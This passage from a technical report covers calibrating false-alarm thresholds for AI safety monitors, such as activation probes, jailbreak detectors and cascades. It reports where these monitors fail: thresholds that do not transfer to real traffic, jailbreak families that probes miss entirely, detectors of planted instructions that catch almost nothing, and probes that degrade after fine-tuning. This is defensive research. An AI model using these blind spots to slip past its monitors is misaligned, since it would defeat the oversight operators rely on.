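 P(true FPR > α) = Σⱼ C(n, j) αʲ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from 0 to r − 1

4. Choose the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, the accepted risk of exceeding the budget.

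The strictest available threshold is the highest calibration score, r = 1. The sum then has only one term, the probability that none of the n scores exceeds q, and the condition becomes

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the minimum sample:

n ≥ log(δ)/log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a budget of 5% requires 59 independent harmless items, a budget of 1% requires 299, and a budget of 0.1% requires 2,995, or roughly three divided by the budget. With fewer items, even a threshold set at the highest score isn't strict enough to support the claim that the FPR is within budget. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that this way of controlling the FPR requires a minimum number of held-out harmless items but no minimum size for the training set.

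The minimum of 299 items can still give a poor threshold. With exactly that many, the monitor can raise an alarm only for texts that score higher than every harmless item in the calibration set, so it may miss most targets. A larger set allows a threshold below the highest harmless score and closer to the plain quantile.

Gao applied the rule to four monitors. With 372 harmless requests and a 5% budget, the threshold was the 12th-highest score, whereas the plain quantile would have been the 19th-highest. With 100 items it was the second-highest, and with 69 it was the highest. The fourth monitor had only 23 independent harmless items, too few even for a 10% budget, which requires 29. Gao therefore set no threshold and let the monitor abstain. It never raised an alarm, so its FPR was zero, but Gao did not count this as a success.

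The extra confidence reduces detection. On the refusal-prediction task, the plain threshold for a 10% budget caught 81.3% of refusals but had an FPR of 11.4% on the test requests. The order-statistic threshold caught 77.8% with an FPR of 8.7%. Some of these test requests also appeared in the training data, so the comparison is better evidence of the size of the trade-off than of whether the bound holds on new requests.

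The bound assumes that the calibration items are independent and come from the same distribution as the live traffic. Rewordings of one question aren't independent, so 59 of them count as closer to one item than to 59. A larger calibration set doesn't correct a mismatch with live traffic, which is the separate problem of threshold transfer. The operator also has to finalize the probe before scoring the calibration set, because the bound doesn't cover a probe tuned on those items.

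Ties make the bound more conservative than necessary, but it still holds if the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled items can also make the original rule too conservative, and proposes an adjusted version that picks a lower-ranked score as the threshold while still controlling the true FPR with high probability.

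### What a conformal threshold promises

Conformal calibration also uses the ranks of harmless scores, but its guarantee is weaker. For a new text with score s, it calculates

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s)/(n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p ≤ α. This p is not the probability that the text is harmless or that it is a target. It is small when few harmless calibration texts score as high as the new one.

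The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration texts and the new harmless text doesn't change the probability of the data. If there are no ties, the new text is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance that it lands in the top fraction α is at most α. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but the converse is false. Gao points out that the order-statistic bound needs the stronger assumption of independence.

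The conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as over new texts. If an operator repeated the whole procedure many times, the average FPR would be at most α. But the operator has only one calibration set, and its threshold may have a higher FPR. The table compares the rules for a budget of 1%, assuming independent items without ties. Each cell gives the number of calibration items above the threshold, followed by the chance that the true FPR is over 1%.

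| Harmless items | Plain quantile | Conformal | Order statistic, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2 (42%) | 2 (42%) | 0 (5%) |
| 1,000 | 10 (58%) | 9 (46%) | 4 (3%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (53%) | 99 (49%) | 83 (5%) |

The conformal threshold is almost the same as the plain quantile. It needs at least 99 calibration items for a budget of 1% and 999 for 0.1%, fewer than the order statistic needs. An operator who has promised that a particular deployed monitor will stay below 1% should use the order statistic. The gap between the order statistic and the plain quantile shrinks with more data. With 10,000 calibration items, the order statistic leaves 0.83% of them above the threshold and the plain quantile leaves 1%.

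Bista and colleagues measured how much conformal thresholds vary with the size of the calibration set, using BERT, a small language model they had trained on emails. With a target FPR of 1%, the average FPR was 0.6% whether they calibrated on 100, 500 or 1,000 legitimate emails. The standard deviation of the FPR across calibration sets fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having humans review everything until enough have accumulated.

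In the experiment with Claude's 11 score values, the conformal rule reduced the FPR from 4.0% to 0.8% and detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, which used ten values, the FPR dropped to 0.1%, well below the 1% target, and detection was only 56.4%, though the emails to be detected included spam as well as phishing. Averaging three randomly sampled scores for each email gave 105 distinct values and a detection rate of 73.2%, at an FPR of 0.5%. Bista and colleagues stress that the conformal rule doesn't improve the ranking of the emails. Someone who knew the test labels could have picked the same threshold directly.

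### When targets are rare

An FPR of 1% sounds low, but the number of false alarms depends on the amount of harmless traffic. Suppose that a million exchanges include ten harmful ones, and that a probe catches 43% of targets at an FPR of 1%, as McKenzie and colleagues' best probe did for high-stakes conversations. The expected numbers are

true alarms = 10 × 0.43 = 4.3

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

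The operator gets about 10,000 false alarms and catches four of the ten harmful exchanges. About one alarm in 2,300 is correct. McKenzie and colleagues' best language-model classifier, which caught 55% at the same FPR, would catch only one more and raise just as many false alarms.

In general, the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

precision = π·TPR/(π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where π is again the share of targets in the traffic. The same probe can look useful or hopeless depending on π:

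| Targets per million exchanges | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8,600 | 9,800 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 430 | 9,990 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 10,000 | 0.04% |

This problem does not show up on a test set in which half the items are targets, where the same probe would have a precision of 98%.

With ten targets per million items, half of the alarms would be correct only if the probe still caught 43% of targets at an FPR of about four in a million. Showing at 95% confidence that the FPR is that low would take almost 700,000 independent harmless items. For very rare targets, a single probe threshold is therefore unlikely to give alarms that people can trust without another check.

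### Measures that focus on low false positive rates

Ordinary AUROC weights all false positive rates (FPRs) equally. FPRs below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight, so a monitor's performance there barely affects the result. Half the weight goes to FPRs above 50%, which few operators would ever use.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used log-space AUROC, which spaces the FPR values evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 10%. Scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, it is

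A = (1/ln 100) ∫ TPR(f)/f df, with f running from 0.001 to 0.1

In log-space AUROC, false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. The example probe with three thresholds has an ordinary AUROC of 0.89 and a log-space AUROC of 0.33. The two values are not directly comparable, because random scores would get 0.5 on the ordinary measure and about 0.02 on the log-space one.

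A simpler measure is the TPR at a single FPR, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered it too noisy. With 2,000 harmless test items, for example, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% depends on the two or three highest scores, so one unusual text can change the result a lot. Averaging over a range of FPRs reduces the noise, but two classifiers can have the same average and differ at the FPR the operator needs. If that FPR is 0.05%, log-space AUROC as defined here doesn't cover it.

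AUROC and performance at the operating point can move in opposite directions, so improving AUROC can make a monitor worse at the threshold it uses. Gao retrained a refusal monitor to maximise only the part of the ROC curve with an FPR below 10%. The overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% budget the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, since Gao had already looked at the test data, and a separate version aimed at a 5% budget failed, with the TPR falling from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that this training method generally helps.

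### How the response to an alarm sets the budget

The right false-alarm budget depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system refuses the request, each false alarm affects a user directly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of exchanges in production, which limited its use. Their newer system refused 0.05%.

If people review the alarms, the budget depends on how many they can handle:

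α ≈ reviews available per day/harmless exchanges per day

A team that can review 200 exchanges a day out of a million can check only about 0.02% of them, so small errors in the FPR matter. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. An FPR of 1% sends roughly 500 legitimate emails to the reviewers each day and an FPR of 1.5% sends about 750, a difference that a balanced test set would barely show.

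A monitor can also use one score to choose among several responses. Bista and colleagues propose leaving an email alone if its conformal p is above 0.10, sending it to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10, and sending it to a specialist if p is between 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.005 or below, the system blocks the email automatically, but staff can reverse the block. Under exchangeability, at most 10% of legitimate emails on average would trigger any response, and at most 0.5% would be blocked. These limits assume that each email is checked once, so a monitor that checks the same conversation repeatedly needs a limit on false alarms for the whole conversation.

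If an alarm only triggers a second automated check, a false alarm uses some computation and perhaps causes a short delay. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that probes could work as first filters at FPRs of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more targets than at 1%. In one of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' two-stage systems, the first classifier, a small language model, passed on about 10% of traffic. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. The second classifier, whose alarms led to refusals, had a threshold at which it flagged 0.1% of WildChat when used alone.

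## Why a threshold that worked in testing fails in use

Before switching on a probe, an operator might argue as follows:

1. The probe has a high AUROC.
2. Its threshold gave 5% false alarms on held-out harmless texts.
3. In use, it will therefore catch most targets at a false positive rate of 5%.

A threshold that worked in testing can be relied on in use only if a high AUROC means good detection at that threshold, live traffic resembles the held-out texts, the monitor checks each task only once, and the monitored model stays the same. Each of these assumptions has failed in some experiments.

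### Real users instead of test prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each. One detector was a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression to 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users.

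The table shows the linear probe's results. Detection rates are averages over twelve jailbreak families, and the ToxicChat thresholds were set using prompts outside the test set.

| Monitored model | AUROC | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, ToxicChat threshold for 5% | Detected, ToxicChat threshold for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
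| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The Dolly thresholds produced 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms as intended. They also made detection look better than it was. The probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of attacks only because it flagged almost 20% of users' harmless prompts. With a threshold suited to those users, it caught 70.5% of attacks at a false-alarm budget of 5% and 36.3% at a budget of 1%.

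A threshold set on 200 prompts will miss its target false positive rate (FPR) somewhat by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could push the FPR to about 9%, but all four of the probe's rates are higher than that. They also calibrated another detector on ToxicChat sets of the same size, which gave a lower FPR than the Dolly prompts did, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

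One reason is that the probe was trained on prompts similar to those used to set its threshold. Of its 800 harmless training prompts, 300 came from Dolly. The calibration prompts were different Dolly prompts, but training had already lowered the probe's scores on prompts of that kind. An operator who splits one dataset into training and held-out parts creates the same problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because two detectors that use no Dolly prompts for their scores also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four models.

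The results were similar on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget. Thresholds set on one collection of real chats transferred imperfectly to the other, but better than thresholds set on Dolly did. All the attacks were published jailbreaks whose creators had not tried to evade these detectors, so detection rates may be lower against attackers who do.

Real traffic also changes over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines monitors for detecting groups of accounts that use a model's answers to copy it. Thresholds set on early weeks flagged 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%, partly because the later weeks contained more extreme individual users. These monitors aren't activation probes, but a probe's threshold also depends on the highest-scoring harmless users, and a short calibration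 period may include few of them.

### Poor ranking or a badly placed threshold

A monitor that misses most targets in use may have the wrong threshold, or its scores may no longer separate targets from harmless texts. To find out which, one can reset the threshold to give the intended FPR on harmless texts from the new traffic, then measure detection again. If detection recovers, only the threshold was wrong.

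*SpecGuard* (2026) detects hidden triggers in a model by measuring how often the model accepts proposed next tokens, a rate that drops when a trigger is present. Harmless summarisation requests also have lower and more variable acceptance rates than maths or coding requests, so a threshold set on one task can be badly wrong for another. The scores still separated the classes, with an AUROC of 0.874 on summarisation, the hardest of four datasets. The paper therefore recommends keeping the detector and setting its threshold on representative traffic.

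In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), moving the threshold did not help text classifiers that detect instructions meant to hijack a model. Their AUROC on indirect attacks was between 0.42 and 0.62. One classifier missed over 98% of these attacks even with a threshold chosen on harmless documents from the same source. Those documents scored so high that limiting false alarms to 1% required a threshold that almost none of the attacks reached.

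*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found both problems in activation probes. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test of harmful against harmless requests. On 70 harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones, the same thresholds blocked between 48 and 69, depending on the probe. Choosing new thresholds with labels from such matched pairs still left an error of 23% to 33%. Within a pair, the harmful request often still scored higher, so the probes had kept some of the relevant information. But the scores varied too much between pairs for one threshold to work on all of them.

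A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss every attack in one family. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a family called SAA, which combines a harmful request with a fixed template and an optimised suffix. On Llama-3, the linear probe ranked these prompts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.586, and caught none of them. On Mistral, its AUROC for the same family was 0.968, but it caught 46.6% of the prompts at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting.

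The Mistral result is possible because an SAA prompt outscores 96.8% of harmless prompts on average, but has to outscore about 99% of them to raise an alarm within a 1% false-alarm budget. If all the attacks in a family score about the same, the monitor catches nearly all of them or nearly none. The SAA prompts probably do score alike, because they repeat a single request with different suffixes.

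The change can be sharp, as it was for MTK, another detector in the study. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples, half of them harmful. On Llama-2, its AUROC for SAA was 0.942. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. If the scores of both classes had been normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with the same AUROC would have caught about 72% at an FPR of 5%.

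An operator who can't accept the extra false alarms has to change the scores themselves. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. These results concern stored examples rather than a probe's training set, but they are a reason to retest every attack family after adding examples of one.

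### Many chances to raise an alarm

The usual threshold limits false alarms per text. An agent working through a task may pass a monitor at every step, and a single alarm can stop the whole task. Suppose each check of a harmless task raises an alarm with probability p, independently of the others. A single check then stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all n checks stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

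P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 5% per check, most harmless tasks with 20 checks would raise an alarm:

| Checks per task | Harmless tasks with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Checks within a task are rarely independent, because they cover much of the same text. Gao points out that without independence, n checks with a rate of p each can give a rate per task anywhere from p to np, capped at 1. For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. The operator therefore can't predict from the rate per check how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

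The operator can fix this by running the monitor on complete harmless tasks, keeping each task's highest score, and setting the threshold from those maxima with a rule such as the order statistic. This accounts for the dependence between checks without having to estimate it. Each task counts as one calibration item, however many checks it contains, so a 5% budget at 95% confidence requires 59 independent harmless tasks. These tasks also have to be about as long as live ones, because more checks tend to produce a higher maximum.

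How much this reduces detection depends on how many checks contain evidence of an attack. With the normal distributions used earlier (mean 0 for harmless scores, 2 for target scores), limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% per check gives a threshold of 1.64. Limiting it to 5% over ten independent checks gives 2.57. If only one check contains evidence of an attack, the higher threshold lowers the chance that this check raises an alarm from 64% to 28%. If all ten contain evidence and their scores are independent, the monitor still detects the attack about 97% of the time at the higher threshold.

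Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small recurrent network on the activations of models that control robots. They calibrated its alarm threshold over whole tasks, counting an alarm at any step of a successful attempt as a false alarm, and tested it on new kinds of task. They looked for a threshold that would, with high confidence, both keep false alarms within a limit and detect at least a minimum share of failures before they happened.

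The threshold met both targets in every run where the procedure found one. On tasks absent from the calibration data, it stayed within the false-alarm limit in only 40% to 86% of those runs, while the comparison methods did so in 0% to 21%. Counting alarms per task therefore solves the accumulation problem, but a threshold calibrated this way can still fail when the tasks change.

### An audit of four monitors

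Gao examined these concerns together in an audit of monitors for four targets. He fixed each threshold on calibration data before testing it on the test data, and used the highest score when a case contained several attempts or checks. The table gives the probe results, excluding refusal requests that also appeared in the training data.

| Target | AUROC | FPR and TPR, 5% budget | FPR and TPR, 10% budget |
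|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusals | 0.942 | 1.8%, 70.7% | 6.4%, 76.6% |
| Planted instructions, last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| Planted instructions, mean over tokens | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
| Browser agent's failures | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

An agent attempted each planted-instruction case ten times and followed the attacker's instruction at least once in 38 cases. The probe that averaged over tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so its thresholds may have been too high for the test cases.

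With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 (19%) of the 75 cases that included a safe attempt. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. A text-based monitor raised 15 false alarms on the same cases, so the mismatch between calibration and test cases wasn't specific to activations.

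Gao concludes that this test is too limited to establish a general failure of activation monitoring. He had required at least 40 cases in which the agent followed the instruction, and the test fell short, so he labels it as having insufficient support. It covered only one model, one type of attack and one layer. The ten attempts also make it a stress test for systems that retry tasks, so it is weak evidence about a single run.

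The probe missed all 38 cases. Although the sample is small, a monitor that caught 8% of such cases would have had less than a 5% chance of missing them all. The probe was therefore almost useless on cases like these at that threshold, despite its AUROC.

For high-stakes prompts, the small calibration set made the threshold for a 5% false positive rate too strict, so the actual rate on test prompts was only 1%. Gao's results on high-stakes prompts and refusals also show that a probe can keep its false positives within budget on new data and still be useful, although neither probe met his requirement of catching 80% of targets at both budgets.

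### When the monitored model changes

A probe's weights apply to the columns of one model's activations at one layer. Another model trained from scratch may represent the same property along a different direction, even if it has the same number of layers and columns. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared the weights of harmful-response probes from four model families. All the cosine similarities were below 0.02 in absolute value, roughly as expected for random directions with thousands of entries.

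*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that ordinary probes performed no better than chance on trivia questions and safety labels when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same width and depth.

Updates to the same model are less drastic but much more common. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four properties on two open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small added matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

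Quantisation barely affected the probes. Between 0.8% and 3.3% of the tested combinations lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, depending on the method. That share rose to 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 54% with QLoRA. About one combination in seven had an AUROC below 0.70 after either kind of fine-tuning. Probes for personal information degraded most often, and probes that separate unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones degraded least often.

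TPR at a low FPR fell more than AUROC. Across all updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but their TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. For the high-stakes probes, the losses were 0.014 and 11.7 points. The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain because each test set contained at most about 150 harmless items.

The information usually survived fine-tuning, because new probes trained on the updated models recovered almost all of the loss. Duan therefore tried to repair the old probes without labels. He ran the original and updated models on the same prompts and fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations h′ back to the old ones. The repaired score is

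s = w·(Ah′) + b

This repaired all 111 stale combinations that he tested. He used a lenient criterion, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70, but many probes did much better than that. The personal-information probes, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

A restored AUROC does not show that the old threshold still works. Suppose an update adds 1 to every score in the normal example. The ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but the FPR at the old threshold of 1.64 rises from 5% to 26%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied base-model probes unchanged to models distilled from other systems' outputs. It found that the probes still worked, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated. It measured their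 performance by AUROC, so this result does not show that the old thresholds still work.

### Probes that work on several models

Portable probes avoid a model's own columns. *Relative Representations* describes each text by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors:

rᵢ = arccos( h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

Here h is the text's activation and aᵢ is the activation of anchor i in the same model. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves these angles unchanged. With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 numbers, whatever the model's width. The main version joins the activations of all layers before measuring the angles, so nobody has to match layers between two models. Moving the probe to a new model then requires one pass over the anchors and no labels.

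On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, but their TPR at a fixed FPR fell further. One task was to predict whether a safety classifier would label an answer as unsafe. On prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails, the AUROC fell from 0.949 on the original model to 0.864 on a new one, and the TPR at a 10% FPR fell from 82.0% to 63.5%. The 63.5% figure applies only if someone has already set the threshold to give a 10% FPR on the new model.

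Probes sometimes perform barely better than chance after transfer. Probes that predict whether a maths solution will be correct had an AUROC of 0.524 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the model's activations did contain information about correctness, but the transferred probes could not use it.

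Anchors also helped when the same model was fine-tuned. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 in AUROC, while probes that used anchors and combined six layers lost at most 0.012. Anchored probes that used a single layer did about as badly as ordinary ones or worse, so combining layers probably accounts for part of the benefit.

Another approach is to learn a map between two models' activations. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns such maps across several layers and uses them to apply one model's probes to another. Learning a map can require a lot of text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probes moved from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 14-billion-parameter one had a mean AUROC of 0.763 with about 5,000 rows of paired activations, and 0.873 with 76,000. The rows needed no labels,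 but the operator must be able to run both models on the same texts.

### What the remedies require

The most direct way to fix a misplaced threshold is to recalibrate it on live traffic, which may need few labels. If ten exchanges in a million are targets, a random sample of 3,000 will usually contain none, so the operator can treat the whole sample as harmless. If one exchange in a hundred is a target, someone has to remove the targets from the sample before it is used to set the threshold. The operator also has to recalibrate whenever the traffic or the model changes substantially.

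A calibration sample also has to preserve the structure of the traffic. For monitors that judge a whole week's activity, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* recommends sampling complete past weeks, because mixing accounts from different weeks destroys the patterns they look for. Even with this sampling, only one of the tests it compared kept false alarms below the intended 1%. If each week counts as one independent item, the order-statistic rule needs 299 weeks of data, or almost six years, for a false-alarm budget of 1%.

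Separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic can prevent false alarms from falling mainly on one kind. In Gao's test of planted instructions, the text monitor had an overall FPR of 2.7% at the 5% setting, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service, where the FPR was 14.3% (2 of 14 cases). Fourteen cases are too few to set a reliable threshold for Slack alone.

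The data requirement grows with the number of groups. The table gives the minimum number of independent harmless items for the order-statistic rule:

| Guarantee | 5% budget | 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 95% confidence | 59 | 299 |
| Ten groups, 95% confidence for each | 590 | 2,990 |
| Ten groups, 95% confidence that all are within budget | 1,040 | 5,280 |

The last row divides the accepted 5% risk equally among the ten groups, so each group needs 104 or 528 items. The operator must also know which group a request belongs to before the monitor scores it. Group thresholds help only if the scores separate targets from harmless texts within each group, and they may reduce detection in groups whose harmless texts score high.

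If there are too few items to support any threshold, the operator can let the monitor abstain, as Gao did for the browser agent. Abstaining needs no further data and avoids a guarantee that the evidence can't support. But the monitor then can't raise an alarm on that traffic, so another classifier or a human reviewer needs to check it.

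## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger classifier

A probe can be the first stage of a cascade. The first classifier in a cascade needs little compute and scores all the traffic. The second needs more compute, is usually a language model that classifies text, and runs only on the cases that are still uncertain after the first.

### One threshold or two

A one-threshold cascade clears every text that scores below the threshold and escalates the rest to the second stage, which decides. A two-threshold cascade clears texts below a lower threshold t₀, raises an alarm for texts above an upper threshold t₁, and escalates only those in between.

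In a one-threshold cascade, an alarm requires a high score from both stages, so the rates multiply:

FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂

FPR₁ is the share of harmless texts that the first stage escalates, and TPR₁ is the share of targets it escalates. FPR₂ and TPR₂ are the shares of those escalated harmless texts and targets that the second stage flags. The cascade flags a text only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage flags it, so it never flags more harmless texts than the second stage would if it read everything. It also misses every target that the first stage clears, so a high TPR matters much more than a low FPR in the first stage.

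The average cost per exchange is

C = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. When targets are rare, f is almost the same as FPR₁.

The table applies this to the example probe and its three thresholds from the first section. It assumes the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second stage, and the second stage would flag 0.1% of harmless texts if it were run on all of them.

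| Probe threshold | Cost, relative to running the second stage on everything | Targets that reach the second stage | Harmless refusals per million, probe alone | Harmless refusals per million, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 40% | 10,000 | At most 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 75% | 100,000 | At most 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 40.1% | 95% | 400,000 | At most 1,000 |

A threshold of 0.2 would be far too low for a probe that refuses requests on its own, since it would turn away 40% of harmless users. In a cascade, the same threshold adds computing time and a short delay for the escalated texts. But escalating this many texts also loses most of the savings in computing time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest false positive rates of 20% to 40% for a first filter. Compared with running the second stage on everything, a cascade reduces computing time by at most a factor of 5 at the 20% rate and 2.5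 at the 40% rate.

In a two-threshold cascade, texts that score above the upper threshold t₁ trigger an alarm without being checked by the stronger classifier, so t₁ has to meet the same false-alarm budget as any refusal threshold.

Operators sometimes accept many false refusals on purpose. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin of its cyber-security classifiers. With the wider margin, the classifiers let fewer dangerous requests through but also block many requests the company would prefer to allow.

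### Cheap first stages compared

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared first stages for a cascade that detects requests for help with biological weapons. They used the same probes and separate classifiers as in their 2025 comparison of pooling rules. The second stage was always the largest classifier, which takes as much compute to run as the monitored model.

They also tried a first stage between a probe and a separate model. They retrained a copy of the monitored model's last layer as a classifier, which shares all the earlier layers with the original. On its own, this classifier performed about as well as a separate one that used 25% as much compute as the monitored model. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance.

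The compute formula shows how much traffic each first stage can escalate before the cascade exceeds a given compute budget. All compute figures in the table are percentages of the monitored model's compute. The first-stage figures are the team's own illustrative values, because the true ones depend on confidential details of the models.

| First stage | Cost of first stage | Share it can escalate, total cost 10% | Share it can escalate, total cost 5% |
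|---|---|---|---|
| EMA probe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Small classifier | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |
| Medium classifier | 9% | 1% | None |

The experimental results match this arithmetic. The EMA probe and the single retrained layer made the best first stages, and each reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally more accurate, but the EMA probe did better when total compute was below 5%, because the retrained layer leaves almost no compute for the second stage. The suffix probe did worse than the EMA probe for the same reason, although the two were about equally accurate on their own.

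The harmless test prompts included many that only sounded dangerous, so the same thresholds would probably escalate a smaller share of ordinary traffic. The team measured performance by log-space AUROC, so the tenfold saving isn't for any single refusal threshold.

The cascade in this study also discarded the first stage's score after deciding whether to escalate a text. It treated every text it didn't escalate as equally harmless, even one that scored just below the threshold. With a high enough threshold, the cascade could therefore do worse than its first stage alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest including the first stage's score in the final score.

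### Escalating the middle of the range

McKenzie and colleagues ranked all test conversations by the probe's score and sent the k% closest to the median to a language model. With k = 20, for example, these are the conversations between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Each escalated conversation received the average of the probe's score and the language model's score, and the others kept the probe's score. The team also tried escalating the conversations with the highest or lowest scores, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's instead of averaging, but escalating those closest to the median and averaging gave the most consistent results.

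For most of the language models tested, combining the probe with the model gave a higher AUROC than using either alone. This was true even for a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model that was less accurate than the probe. With a fine-tuned Llama-8B as the second stage, escalating 40% of conversations gave the same AUROC as running Llama-8B on all of them. The prompted Llama-70B was the best classifier, but the cascade came close to it with a fraction of the compute.

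The median rule works on these test sets because half the conversations are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the classes. In traffic with ten targets per million exchanges, the median is the score of an ordinary harmless text. The rule would send texts that hardly need checking to the second stage, while a high-scoring attack would keep its probe score. An operator would have to replace the percentiles with fixed thresholds around the scores where targets and harmless texts overlap.

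Kramár and colleagues used fixed thresholds for their cyber-attack monitor. One version escalated cases whose scores fell within a symmetric band around the probe's own alarm threshold. A better version searched over all pairs of t₀ and t₁ on the validation data, so the band could extend further on one side. This helps when false alarms and misses have very different weights, as they did here.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about 2% of the cost. In another summary of the results, the probe deferred to Flash 8% of the time and the cascade beat both the probe and Flash. The probe costs almost nothing, so if the deferred prompts were of average length, the cascade would cost about 8% as much as Flash alone. The two figures may therefore refer to different settings, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average.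 Flash's cost depends on prompt length, and some of the test prompts had over 900,000 tokens.

Beyond a certain point, deferring more prompts raised the error again. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning.

The evidence for these rankings is weak. Kramár and colleagues warn that most error bars overlap, and they used the test data to identify the best operating points. The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because it follows from how few prompts reach the second stage.

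### Why two classifiers can beat the better one

It may seem odd that adding a weaker classifier can improve on a stronger one. It works when the two make different mistakes.

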